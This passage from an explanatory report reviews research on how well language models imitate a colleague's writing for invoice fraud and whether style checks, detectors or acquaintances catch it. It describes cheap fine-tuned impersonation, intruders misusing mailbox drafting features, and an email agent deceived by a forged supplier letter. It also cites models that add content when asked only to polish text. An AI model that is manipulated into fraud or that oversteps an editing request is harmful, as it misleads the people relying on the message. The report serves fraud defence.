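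Software can easily search old mail for sentences that match those in a new message, but a match would be weak evidence of fraud. Reviewers repeated whole sentences even when writing about unrelated products, and someone who approves invoices every week presumably repeats sentences more often.

### Consistent writers are easier to imitate

Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 most consistent writers among 2,144 reviewers, so that the models would have a stable style to learn. The chosen reviews by any one person were 0.131 apart on average, compared with 0.197 for reviewers in general.

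This choice probably raised the success rates. Even among these 100, the more consistent writers were easier to imitate. The rank correlation between how scattered a writer's reviews were and how far the imitations were from them was 0.66 for Gemini and 0.51 for Claude (1 would be perfect agreement). It was about 0.37 to 0.45 for the two GPT models and Grok, and too weak to be statistically significant for DeepSeek. Part of this correlation is probably a mathematical effect, because a scattered set of texts is on average further from any new text than a tight set with the same centre.

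How unusual a writer's style was made no reliable difference to how easily the models could imitate it. Habits such as a director's frequent dashes and "ta" could give a model something obvious to copy, or could make the style too individual to copy well, but neither effect held across the models.

Consistent writing also helps the defender. The check used a single threshold based on the whole population, although all the reviews by each of these 100 people were within 0.265 of one another. A company could set a tighter threshold for someone who writes so uniformly, and many of Gemini's successful imitations might then fail. Gupta and Ishihara did not try personal thresholds. The hardest person to protect may be a moderately consistent writer whose own messages vary too much for a tight threshold.

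### Everyday emails, news, forums and blogs

In the largest of these experiments, *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, could imitate 400 people who had written emails, news articles, forum posts or blogs. They had a different model summarise a real text, then gave the model under test the summary and five other samples by the same writer. The model wrote its own version, and two neural verifiers judged whether it and the original were by the same person. Each tested model produced more than 40,000 texts.

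The verifiers accepted about 96% of the imitated emails and 95% to 97% of the imitated news articles. They accepted 50% to 66% of the imitated forum posts, depending on the model, and 17% to 21% of the imitated blogs. The verifiers had been right 88% to 91% of the time on pairs of human texts, so their errors on the imitations were not simply due to poor overall accuracy.

The email figure is weaker evidence of style imitation than it seems. In a control condition, four of the models also wrote emails from the summary alone, without seeing any samples of the person's writing. The verifiers accepted about 85% of those, and providing samples added only about 11 percentage points. Both versions of each email dealt with the same events, presumably with many of the same names, and Wang and colleagues had not masked topic words.

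An attacker could still exploit this weakness by reading the director's mailbox to learn which suppliers, invoices and projects the director writes about. If a check gives higher scores to messages on familiar subjects, the attacker can pass it without imitating the director's punctuation.

Another test by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence of the samples' effect. Classifiers trained on each person's earlier emails picked the five most likely authors from 150 candidates. The right person was among the five for 80% of genuine emails, 56% to 62% of imitations based on samples, and 27% to 29% of texts written from the summary alone. Guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. Subject matter helps the classifiers here too, but the samples roughly doubled the rate, so the models had reproduced something of how these people write.

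Increasing the number of samples from two to ten hardly improved the results. In a smaller follow-up test, acceptance fell from 95% to 81% when Wang and colleagues chose samples on the same topic as the new email. They suggest that samples on a single topic show less of the writer's range.

They also ran the texts through GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing. It classed nearly all emails written without samples as machine-made. With five samples, 54% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails passed as human but only 17% of GPT-4o's did, possibly because the detector is better at recognising OpenAI's models. Among blogs and forum posts, at most 21% passed. Samples seem to reduce the detectable signs of machine writing most in emails, which may partly explain why Zeng and Nini's verifiers gave their least confident results on emails.

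### Higher success with fan fiction

*Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest claim that language models can defeat authorship verification, reporting success rates of up to 78% for impersonation. An attempt counted as a success if the verifier correctly rejected the original text but attributed the rewritten version to the target author.

The 78% is the best result for one of five target authors, all prolific writers of fan fiction. Results for the others varied widely, down to 11%. The two main language models averaged 50% and 55%, which is still a serious failure for a verifier. These were small models that anyone can download, and they were already old compared with those in Gupta and Ishihara's test. Four of the five authors were easier to imitate from three stories than from everything available, so the attacker needed little material.

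Alperin and colleagues used only one verifier, a neural network, on extracts of about 250 tokens. They left it to future work to test whether an AI detector would catch the rewritten text. One of their printed examples suggests that a human might, because it turns a plain third-person passage into first-person slang, including "Holy crap".

### Why the results disagree

More elaborate prompting doesn't explain the gap between these experiments. Zeng and Nini's voting procedure did no better than a one-sentence prompt, Gupta and Ishihara's detailed prompt changed little for most models, and Wang and colleagues gained almost nothing from extra samples. Letting the attacker test drafts against the verifier and keep the ones that pass might matter much more, and would make a 2.5% success rate much less reassuring. Neither Zeng and Nini nor Gupta and Ishihara allowed this.

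Results depend heavily on the verifier. STAR firmly rejected the same imitations that AdHominem scored as nearly undecided. Wang and colleagues trained their own networks on unmasked text and compared each imitation with a human text on the same subject, which made acceptance likely. Alperin and colleagues attacked only one network. A company would trust style checks too much if it read only about STAR, or give up on them too early if it read only about the fan fiction.

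The kind of writing also matters, and verifiers had trouble with emails. Zeng and Nini's were least certain about them, and Wang and colleagues' accepted nearly all the imitations. Office emails have conventional forms and business vocabulary, so a model that can write a competent business email already matches part of how a colleague writes. Blogs leave more room for personal habits, and models imitated them badly, while forum posts fell in between. Zeng and Nini also cite Jemama and Kumar, who found that models given several samples can successfully imitate academic essays, which are also fairly regular in form.

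All of these tests used texts longer than the director's request. Alperin and colleagues' verifier judged about 250 tokens, Wang and colleagues' emails averaged 309 words, and Gupta and Ishihara's reviews ran to about 700. The high success rates in the first two experiments therefore partly reflect the length of the texts. Wang and colleagues excluded every email under 100 words, which removes most messages in which people ask each other for quick favours.

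Headline figures are less reliable when an experiment has few targets. With five authors, the best result may reflect the particular author imitated more than the abilities of language models. The experiments with 100 reviewers and 150 email writers better indicate how well models can imitate the average person, although Gupta and Ishihara's reviewers were unusually consistent.

The low success rates in the reviews therefore give the finance employee's company little reassurance. These rates come from long, informal texts and a verifier that seems to benefit from the models' own signatures. The evidence on email is weaker and less favourable to the defender.

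### Training a model on one writer

Almost all the tests so far used models without extra training on the target's writing. The exception is one of the two methods that Alperin and colleagues tried, which fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on the target's stories. It succeeded 44% of the time on average, against about 50% for a newer model that was only given the stories as samples. GPT-2 is so much weaker than current models that this result is poor evidence of what fine-tuning can do now. Zeng and Nini left fine-tuning out because it needs substantial data and resources, and Wang and colleagues left it out because ordinary users have too few samples. Those reasons are sensible when the attacker is an amateur or the aim is a writing assistant, but they don't suit an account takeover well. The intruder may have years of sent mail and a large payment to gain, and Iofinova and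 colleagues estimate that the training is cheap.

A language model can learn one person's style from training. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model from scratch on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others, so it had learned something particular to that author. The researchers also used the method to confirm that R. P. Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, originally credited to L. Frank Baum. They did not test imitations.

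The best evidence on fine-tuned imitation comes from literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 well-known authors and had it write excerpts of up to 450 words in their styles. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts that models wrote from prompts containing writing samples, but 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Pangram flagged none of the human-written excerpts, so oversensitive settings do not explain its results.

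If LUAR and STAR reject prompted imitations partly because they look machine-made, fine-tuning may remove that cue, and the verifiers would have to tell the director's style from a close copy without it. Chakrabarty and colleagues' results don't show how well they would do, because the study used AI detectors and human readers rather than authorship verifiers, and a text that passes as human may still not pass as the director's.

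In tests by Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. At the prices they assumed, $25 pays for training on just under 900,000 tokens, or perhaps 650,000 words. A director who sends twenty fifty-word emails every working day writes about 250,000 words a year, so three years of sent mail would give an intruder a comparable amount. Within the range tested, readers were no more satisfied with imitations of authors who had more text.

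However, a novelist's books are long, polished and written in a sustained voice, whereas a sent-mail folder contains thousands of short messages on different subjects to different people. A model might learn less about style from these messages, or they might be exactly the examples it needs to write another one.

### Later models

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the start of 2026, so even Gupta and Ishihara's results describe an earlier generation. A more capable model does not necessarily imitate writers better. GPT-5.2 was much stronger than the models Alperin and colleagues used, yet none of its reviews passed. However, the two experiments differed in too many ways to compare directly.

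A company also can't assume that the next model will be as poor at imitation as the last. The gap between Gemini and its competitors came largely from how freely each model copied its samples, and a developer could change that in any release, perhaps unintentionally. A company that wants to rely on a style check would have to keep repeating the test with current models and its own kind of email.

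## Experiments on whether acquaintances notice an imitation

Gupta and Ishihara caution that an imitation may deceive its recipient even if verification software rejects it. Several research teams have asked friends, relatives and colleagues to judge imitations of someone they know. Most judges did better than guessing, but usually not by much.

### Three minutes with a friend or a machine

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers built imitations of twelve people from their private text messages and recruited 114 participants who knew at least one of the twelve. In each chat, a participant texted for three minutes with either the real person or a language model posing as that person, then decided which it had been. The researchers revealed the answer before the participant's next chat. There were about 1,000 chats and 6,500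 messages, so a chat averaged only six or seven messages, counting both sides.

The researchers prompted each of three commercial models with one hand-picked excerpt of 15 to 38 messages. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a small eight-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Each training example paired a conversation up to some point with the reply the person actually sent next. Most of the models also had a memory, a store of notes that a language model had made from the person's old conversations. Before each reply, a program looked up the notes that seemed relevant and added them to the prompt.

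| Who or what was replying | Memory of the person's life | Taken for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | Yes | 5.4% |
| o1, prompted | Yes | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | Yes | 25.0% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 replies | Yes | 25.4% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 replies | Yes | 35.1% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on about 13,000 replies | No | 42.1% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on about 13,000 replies | Yes | 44.4% |
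| The real person | – | 70.5% |

The last row is the baseline for the others. Participants took their own friend or relative for a machine in 29.5% of chats, so even a perfect copy would have passed only about 70% of the time. The best imitation passed 63% as often as the person it imitated.

Acquaintances were only 1.6 times as likely to say "yes, that's her" when the real person was typing as when the best model was. Against GPT-4o the ratio was 13, which makes that answer fairly good evidence. They were 1.9 times as likely to say "that's a machine" when the best model was typing as when the real person was. If one payment request in 100 is fraudulent and the finance employee makes errors at these rates, a feeling that the message doesn't sound like the director would raise the probability of fraud from 1% to about 1.9%.

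The experiment's design probably contributed to the false alarms. Only 285 of the chats were with a real person, and participants who learned the answer each time could notice that most of their partners were machines, which made it sensible to doubt everybody. At work, where nearly every message is genuine, people would presumably raise fewer false alarms and accept more imitations. Learning the answers didn't measurably improve participants' judgement, since accuracy was about the same in later rounds as in earlier ones.

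### Style without memories

The Llama model without notes about the person's life passed in 42.1% of chats. Adding the notes raised this by about two percentage points, well within the margin of error, so nearly all of the model's success came from its training on the person's replies. That training can teach a few facts as well as a writing style, but it stores facts unreliably, as one of the published chats shows.

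The topic was the first expensive thing the person had ever bought. The model, which had no memory, invented a 4K camera and wrote that it had sold the camera for lack of time. The participant was surprised and asked about the photography. The model replied, "its all behind me now tbh". The participant judged the partner human, with a score of 6 out of 7, but remarked that they couldn't remember the person being into photography. Because the style was right, the participant doubted their own memory instead of the partner.

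To separate style from knowledge, Shi and colleagues wrote general conversation topics that needed no personal information, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and personal topics, such as a favourite holiday. On personal topics, the memory raised the model's average score for seeming human from 3.5 to 4.2 on the seven-point scale. On general topics, the score fell from 3.5 to 3.2, perhaps because the model sometimes inserted a detail from the memory where it didn't belong. Neither change is large compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

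This result is discouraging for the finance employee, because a request to change bank details is closer to the pineapple question than to the holiday. Writing it requires hardly any knowledge of the director's life, and the few business facts needed are in the mailbox.

### How much writing the imitation needed

Fine-tuning on 500 replies was enough to match Claude, the best prompted model. A director who sends twenty emails a day writes 500 in five weeks. The training replies averaged 21 tokens, about the length of the bank-details request. Shi and colleagues put the computing cost at under $5, less than Chakrabarty and colleagues paid to imitate novelists.

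However, the comparison puts prompting at a disadvantage. Claude's prompt included at most 38 messages as a guide to style, while the smallest training set had 500 replies with the conversations around them. All the models in the experiment date from 2024, and current models can take in thousands of messages in a single prompt, so the 25% figure is a poor guide to what an attacker could now achieve by prompting alone.

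Prompted and fine-tuned models also failed in different ways. The prompted models were too polished and, above all, too enthusiastic. One participant rejected a Claude imitation that had the right abbreviations and slang because the friend was never that keen about anything. The fine-tuned models got the tone right but sometimes changed the subject or their opinion abruptly. Shi and colleagues suspect this came from the training data, since real text conversations change direction in response to events the messages don't mention.

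### Questions that exposed the imitation

Participants who asked about the present consistently caught the models. In a chat about a party to watch American football, for example, they asked about the recent Super Bowl halftime show. Asking where the other person was at that moment, or what it was like there, also worked. The models stayed in character when asked "Are you AI?", so that question did not expose them. The trick prompts that some participants had learned for exposing chatbots also failed.

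The models that Shi and colleagues tested couldn't search the web, so their ignorance of current events isn't a basic limit of language models, as the paper treats it. An attacker today can connect a model to a search engine and use it to find out who sang at halftime. The question about the person's whereabouts is harder for an attacker to answer, although an intruder in the director's account may also be able to read the director's calendar.

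### Knowing a person and knowing how they text

Shi and colleagues asked participants how close they were to the person, how often the two of them texted, and how familiar they were with AI. Texting frequency and familiarity with AI predicted whether participants judged correctly, but closeness did not. Even siblings and good friends had trouble recognising the person if they seldom exchanged messages.

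This makes sense if people recognise a writer from having read many of that person's messages, rather than from knowing the person. An assistant who handles the director's mail all day may be a fairly good judge. A colleague who has had lunch with the director every week for ten years, but rarely gets an email from them, may be a bad one without realising it.

### Friends compared with strangers

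Someone who has never met the director is even less able to spot an imitation, as Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Individual Turing Test*. They used about 73,000 of one volunteer's private messages, spanning about ten years, to build five imitations on another small downloadable model. The volunteer and the five imitations answered the same 60 prompts. Half were everyday chat, such as what news the person had seen recently, and half asked for opinions. Judges then ranked the six answers to each prompt by how likely they were to be the volunteer's.

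Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answer first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and background, significantly preferred the answers of a model that had notes from the volunteer's messages but was not fine-tuned on the messages.

The acquaintances ranked that kind of imitation lowest. Guo and colleagues also compared two versions that looked up the same sort of old messages, only one of which was fine-tuned. The acquaintances ranked the fine-tuned version higher 69% of the time. Fine-tuning helped mostly with everyday chat, where brevity and informal phrasing matter, while access to old messages helped mostly with opinions. For example, when asked whether big cities or small towns were more appealing, the volunteer chose big cities. The model with fine-tuning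 alone replied that it was a tough question and asked for the other person's view, which sounds natural but doesn't give an opinion. Combining both methods produced the best imitations.

The experiment had only one volunteer, and the judges always saw the real answer alongside the imitations. A finance employee who receives a forged request from a director has no genuine version to compare it with, which makes the judgment harder than ranking several candidates. Even so, the difference between friends and strangers matters in a large company, where the person who pays the invoices may never have met the executive who approves them.

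In *How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?*, Ng, Tse and colleagues (2024) had ten ordinary people fill in a questionnaire about their lives, opinions and ways of talking, and gave the answers to several prompted systems. At least seven acquaintances of each person then saw pairs of answers to new questions and tried to pick the human one. The researchers had first corrected the spelling and standardised the capitalisation and spacing in all the answers. The acquaintances picked the machine's answer 43% of the time overall and 48% of the time for the best system, where guessing would give 50%. Those systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, yet participants in the later study by Shi and colleagues, who saw messages with their original spelling and punctuation, nearly always spotted GPT-4o's imitations. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that friends recognise typing habits,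 which fine-tuning copies best, more readily than a person's way of thinking.

### When nobody mentions AI

In the experiments described so far, the judges knew that a machine might be writing. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) concealed this possibility in *Who are you?*. Their participants believed they were playing a game among friends, in which one player imitates another and a third has up to ten minutes to work out who is who. The players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. They could not ask private questions, such as what one person had given another for a birthday, so they had to rely mostly on each other's manner of writing.

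Thirty students first played the game without any AI. They identified the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is statistically no better than chance, so people can also imitate their friends well. Players who guessed wrong were 72% confident on average, compared with 86% for those who guessed right. Of the ten groups, the one with the closest friends got every round wrong, while the next two closest got every round right. Knowing a friend well helps both in spotting an imitation and in writing one.

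The AI then imitated one of the researchers. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, without fine-tuning. For each reply, it searched an archive of 434,000 messages to and from him and put the most relevant passages into the prompt, along with a personality test, a description of his writing habits and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends and colleagues, who had known him for two to thirteen years, each chatted with him and the AI at the same time. Seven of them chose the AI as the real person. When the AI competed with a friend who was imitating him, it won seven rounds out of ten.

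With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. The researcher was also at a disadvantage because he was answering two chats at once, while each chat had its own copy of the AI. The participants' suspicions are more informative. They had spent the session looking for an impostor, but when the researchers asked outright at the end whether any player might have been an AI, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

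The friends who noticed something wrong mostly noticed that the AI overdid his habits. It overused his emojis, opened three messages the same way, and wrote "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, which he normally saved for the end. Jamie Starbuck likewise overused his wife's semicolons when he imitated her. Other friends noticed that the AI dodged direct questions and never argued back, even when one of them called it incompetent. One player correctly recognised the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party.

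### Answers from the chief executive

*The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) reports a field experiment inside a company, a setting closer to office mail than friends' text messages are. An AI was trained on the chief executive's past communications, and employees were asked to tell its answers from the chief executive's own. They identified the AI's answers 59% of the time, so about two in five passed as the chief executive's. This figure alone doesn't give a likelihood ratio, which also depends on how often employees doubted genuine answers. But employees did only slightly better than guessing even though they knew that some answers came from a machine, and the person being imitated was one a fraudster would want to imitate. The AI was also a system from 2024 or earlier.

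### From a conversation to a single email

A recipient at work has much less evidence than most of these participants had, because nearly all the clues that exposed the imitations take several messages to appear. Overuse of an emoji shows only by the third or fourth time, and in a two-sentence request the model has no questions to dodge and no room to change the subject abruptly. An attacker can also have the model write ten versions of an email and send the best one, whereas the models in the chats had to reply as the conversation went on.

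Short messages are hard to judge even when people write the imitations. Lazbin, in *The Impact of Message Length and Medium on Imitation Attack Creation*, paid online workers to copy the style of three other people in text messages of about 90 characters, tweets of about 120 and emails of about 300. Ten judges read four genuine messages by one of the three and decided whether a fifth was by the same person. They were right 55% of the time overall and about 62% of the time for emails, but their accuracy on text messages and tweets was statistically no different from guessing. The director's request, at 113 characters, is between those text messages and tweets in length. Lazbin's judges were strangers who had learned each style from four messages, so someone who has read the director's mail for years should do better. No one has measured how much better on a message that short.

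Wellyanto and colleagues point out that people normally assume others are who they claim to be, so an imitation that goes unnoticed in a game about spotting impostors would probably pass more easily in everyday life. The participants in these studies were mostly young, and many studied or worked in computing. Shi and colleagues found that familiarity with AI improved people's judgement, so they expect a more typical group to do worse.

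In some ways, an employee is better placed than the participants were to notice an imitation. Little depended on the participants' answers in chats about pizza or elephants, whereas a request to redirect a supplier's money may make an employee read more carefully, or may seem odd however well it matches the director's style. None of the experiments tested this, because none used an imitation to ask an unsuspecting person to do something.

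## What happens to a style check when the real colleague writes with AI

Suppose the bank-details request is genuine, but the director has an AI assistant tidy it up. The finance employee receives: "Good morning, could you please update the bank details for our packaging supplier before Thursday's payment run? The new details are attached. Kind regards, J." The dash and the "ta" are gone. An employee who judges messages by their style now has reason to doubt a genuine one. If the director does this every week, the employee will get used to it and then accept polite, well-punctuated requests from anyone.

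### Editing a machine's draft

People who edit a model's draft can bring it only part of the way to their own style. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, studied 81 people recruited online. Each chose six kinds of text in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote two alone. For the other four, they listed the details to include, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the list into a draft, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

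The researchers compared the texts using LUAR. Editing moved the drafts towards the participant's own unassisted writing by 0.55, a medium-sized change on a scale nearly the same as Cohen's d. The drafts moved less towards other participants' writing, so people were adding something of their own and not just making the text sound generally human. But the finished texts were still much closer to other machine-written texts than to the participant's unassisted writing (a gap of 1.43 on that scale). They were also closer to other participants' edited drafts than to the participant's own unassisted writing.

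The participants didn't notice this. They rated their edited drafts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future when style matters. A director who sincerely says "I put it in my own words" may therefore still fail a style check.

Many of the edits that worked added small irregularities, such as British spellings, odd punctuation and probable typing errors. One participant changed "behavior" to "behaviour" in an apology and added "to put it mildly!"

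The measured gap may be somewhat too large, because Baumler and colleagues had only two unassisted texts per person, written for different tasks from the edited ones. But the gap may be larger in routine work messages, because the participants had chosen tasks where they cared how they sounded. Few directors will spend two minutes editing a request about packaging invoices to make it sound like them.

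### Polishing a message the person wrote

Even when a person writes the message and a model only improves it, the model can remove much of the writer's recognizable style. In *The Assistant Erased You* (2026), Malik and Awan tested this on emails by 20 Enron employees. They gave LUAR, a program that compares writing styles, samples of each person's original emails, then used it to identify which of the 20 had written a new one. LUAR identified the writer of 71% of the original emails, but only 19% after a model had rewritten the same emails for clarity and professionalism. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

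Part of the original 71% accuracy came from names in signatures and from quoted text. With those removed, accuracy was 58% before rewriting and still about 19% after it. The main rewriting model was very small, but GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini Flash model lowered accuracy about as much.

The score of a simpler program, which counts short runs of characters and words, fell only from 94% to 65%. This is weak evidence that it would work better in an office, because such programs also pick up subject matter, which rewriting leaves mostly intact. On news articles, where each journalist covered a fixed subject, rewriting barely affected even LUAR's score, so a check can keep working after rewriting by recognising the subject rather than the writer.

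The effect on a style check depends heavily on how much the assistant changes. On blogs, heavy rewriting lowered LUAR's score by 66.5 percentage points, while an older kind of grammar corrector that doesn't generate new text lowered it by 15. But a language model asked to correct grammar can also change a lot. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Haining Wang, 2023), a survey updated in September 2026, describes a related experiment by Uluslu and colleagues, in which software guessed the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was right 89% of the time on the originals, 85% after minimal corrections by hand, 65% after a language model had corrected the grammar without restrictions, and 29% after paraphrasing. The software wasn't identifying individuals, but colleagues who write in a second language have an obvious reason to use these tools, and may lose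 some of the habits by which others recognize them.

Collecting more messages doesn't solve the problem. In Malik and Awan's test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified every author once eight original posts were pooled, but its accuracy on AI-rewritten posts levelled off at about 50%. Pooling averages out random variation in wording, but it can't remove a change that the assistant makes to every message.

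### Colleagues who begin to sound alike

The changes also go in much the same direction whoever the writer is. Van Nuenen's *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style, such as word length, contractions and commas. When asked to improve the stories, all three models shifted each of the 13 features in the same direction. They used fewer function words, which stylometry relies on heavily, and a more varied vocabulary. Contractions fell by 31% and commas rose by 67%.

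The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The director's writing used to stand out partly because it had dashes where other people put commas. That habit may no longer distinguish anyone in an office where everyone polishes their mail with language models.

Telling the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by only 32%. The models mostly stopped removing contractions, but they still cut function words and varied the vocabulary. Malik and Awan also found that most of the loss measured by LUAR remained when they used such an instruction.

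van Nuenen's program also tried to match each rewritten story to its original among the 300, using style alone. It succeeded for 14% of GPT-5.4's rewrites but for less than 2% of Claude's and Gemini's, so a company's choice of assistant may affect how recognisable its staff remain. These were stories of about 244 words, and a 19-word request gives a model less to change, though also less to leave alone.

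Not all writing has converged. Haining Wang cites a finding by Kiefer and colleagues that a German collection of texts from 2004 to 2025 showed no measurable shift in the AI era. The laboratory results describe what happens to a text that goes through an AI assistant, so the effect on an office depends on how many of its messages go through one.

Colleagues are likely to use AI for important business mail. For *From Text to Self*, Fu, Foell and colleagues (2024) collected 274 diary entries from 14 people who used AI tools to modify real messages before sending them. The participants found the tools more suitable for formal relationships than informal ones, and more useful when the stakes were high. They also complained that the tools made messages long-winded and too emotional. Friends in Shi and colleagues' experiment rejected chatbot imitations because they were too enthusiastic, which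 is a similar fault, so a real colleague who uses such a tool can arouse the same suspicion as an impostor.

### A false-alarm rate that is missing

These experiments don't show how often a style check would wrongly flag a message that a colleague had polished with AI. Malik and Awan had the software choose among 20 known writers, always including the true author, whereas a company has to accept or reject a single claimed author. Haining Wang's survey doesn't give a false-alarm rate for machine-edited text either.

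AI polishing could make a flag much weaker evidence of fraud. Suppose a check flags 11% of the director's unassisted messages, as in the Amazon example, and 60% of those polished with AI, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the director polishes half of their messages, the overall false-alarm rate is about 36%. A flag on a payment request would then raise the probability of fraud from 1% to about 2.5%, instead of 8%.

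A low score can now also have an innocent explanation, because a departure from someone's usual style can come from a different author or from the same author using a chatbot. *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?* (Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues, 2025) uses authorship verification to estimate how much AI helped a student write an assignment. For forensic work, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recommends treating AI involvement as a competing hypothesis, and an analyst of the director's mail would have to do the same.

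A company might try to fix this by adding the director's AI-polished emails to the known texts. The check would then probably raise fewer false alarms, but it would also learn the assistant's style, which the director shares with everyone else who uses it. In Baumler and colleagues' study, participants' edited drafts resembled one another more than they resembled each person's own writing, so the check would probably accept more messages the director didn't write. An attacker could benefit just by using the same assistant.

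### Assistants that copy the user's voice

Mail providers are trying to make drafts sound less generic. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (May 2026) describes a feature, Help me write, that matches drafts to the tone and style of the user's previous emails. It can also add facts from the user's Gmail and Google Drive. According to Google's help page, it does both without explicit instructions, and a "Sources" button lists the emails and documents it used. Neither the announcement nor the help page specifies how many old emails the feature reads or how far back it goes.

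The May version was for paying business and enterprise customers, individual subscribers and schools with an AI add-on. Users must have Gmail's smart features turned on, and administrators can set the default for their staff, according to a 2025 Google notice. In November, Sood (2026) reported in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* that Google was extending Help me write to many more work and school accounts, for users aged 18 and over.

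Outlook's method is more manual. Microsoft's *Ask Copilot to make email drafts sound like you* tells users to work out what is typical of their writing and describe it in the settings of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The example instruction is to write short, direct emails in a friendly tone, signed with the user's first name. Users need a Copilot licence and have to switch the feature on.

Copilot is also getting a "communication memory", which summarises a user's emails, chats and meeting transcripts to fit its answers to their work. itelio's *Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, a republished Microsoft notice, says the feature is on by default for licensed users and that administrators can control it. Topedia's *New Microsoft 365 Copilot data processing control for Enhanced Personalization* (2025, since updated) says the rollout would end in December 2026.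 The memory holds highlights of what people discussed, much like the notes that Shi and colleagues gave their imitations, and isn't described as a record of style.

If these features work well, they will restore some of the familiarity that polishing removes, and "ta" may reappear in the director's drafts. The makers' documentation contains no tests of how closely the features match a user's style, so independent tests would be useful. But a close match would create a different problem, because anyone signed in to the account could use the software to produce the same "ta".

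### The same feature after an account takeover

An intruder in the director's mailbox may be able to use its built-in drafting feature to imitate the director. With a feature like Gmail's, the intruder might only have to type "ask finance to change the packaging supplier's bank details before Thursday". The feature would look up the supplier and the earlier correspondence and write the request in the director's style. In Outlook, an intruder who can open the settings could read the director's own description of that style.

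This is an inference from how the features work, and neither company's instructions discuss it. It also depends on the kind of access. Someone with a stolen web session can probably use whatever the director can use, while someone who can only download mail through another program may not have the assistant. Developers could limit what these features will draft, but a request to update a supplier's details is routine office work.

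This is a bigger problem for a style check than a good imitation, because the director's genuine drafts and the intruder's false ones would come from the same model and the same old emails. There might be no difference in style for software or a colleague to find.

### Agents that send the mail themselves

Some assistants can now send messages as well as write them. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, another republished notice, announced that users could draft, edit and send Outlook mail from Copilot's chat window from late March 2026. An AI agent can carry out a task in several steps. Microsoft describes one, Copilot Cowork, that sends emails, schedules meetings and posts in Teams on the user's behalf, with human approval at each step.

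Suppose the director tells such an agent to deal with the packaging supplier's new bank details. The agent finds the supplier's letter and writes a message to finance, which the director approves. The account is genuine and the director authorised the request, but the agent wrote the whole message. The employee would be wrong to reject it for not sounding like the director, just as they would be with a message written by a secretary.

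However, approval does not always mean that the director checked the message. The director may have read it carefully or hurried through it as one of many approvals that morning. A forged letter from the supplier can also deceive the agent, and an intruder who controls the session may be the one approving each step.

Even light editing by a model can make a message say something its sender didn't intend. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models asked to edit people's essays changed the argument as well as the style. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes a case where a model asked only to polish a review added new information. In a payment request, an added "urgently" or "today" could matter.

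### Would an AI detector help?

A company could use an AI detector to flag machine-written requests as suspicious, but detectors have trouble with the mix of human and AI writing that offices now produce. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared texts from eight models in five domains. Text that the models had generated was less predictable and richer in vocabulary than human writing, as Zeng and Nini also found. Text that the models had only edited became more predictable and slightly richer in vocabulary, so measures of style were much less effective at separating it from human text.

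The amount of human editing also affects the result. In Baumler and colleagues' study, the participant's edits to the apology changed the score from the detector Pangram from almost certainly AI to almost certainly human, although most of the model's wording remained. Lighter edits to a set of wedding vows did not change the score. An attacker can make such edits too, or avoid detection by fine-tuning a model, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did.

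Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be of little use for checking payment requests. If 1% of requests in the director's name are fraudulent, every fraudster uses AI, and the director drafts half of all genuine requests with it, a flag raises the probability of fraud from 1% to about 2%. The flag becomes even less informative as more honest staff use AI assistants.

The table shows what a perfect style check and a perfect detector would report in five situations, assuming the drafting feature copies the director's style well.

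| What happened | Matches the director's style | Machine-written | Director wants the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director typed the request | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent wrote it in a generic style and the director approved it | No | Yes | Yes |
| A drafting feature wrote it in the director's voice and the director sent it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder used the same drafting feature | Yes | Yes | No |
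| An intruder resent the director's request from last March with a new attachment | Yes | No | No |

Both tests give the same results for a request that the director typed this morning and an old one that an intruder sent again. They also give the same results whether the director or the intruder uses the drafting feature. Better text-analysis software can't distinguish these cases, because the difference is in who sent the message and why.

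Intruders already reply to employees who write back with doubts, and an AI assistant can now draft those replies in the colleague's voice, with the correct invoice number.

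## Field experiments on AI-written spear phishing
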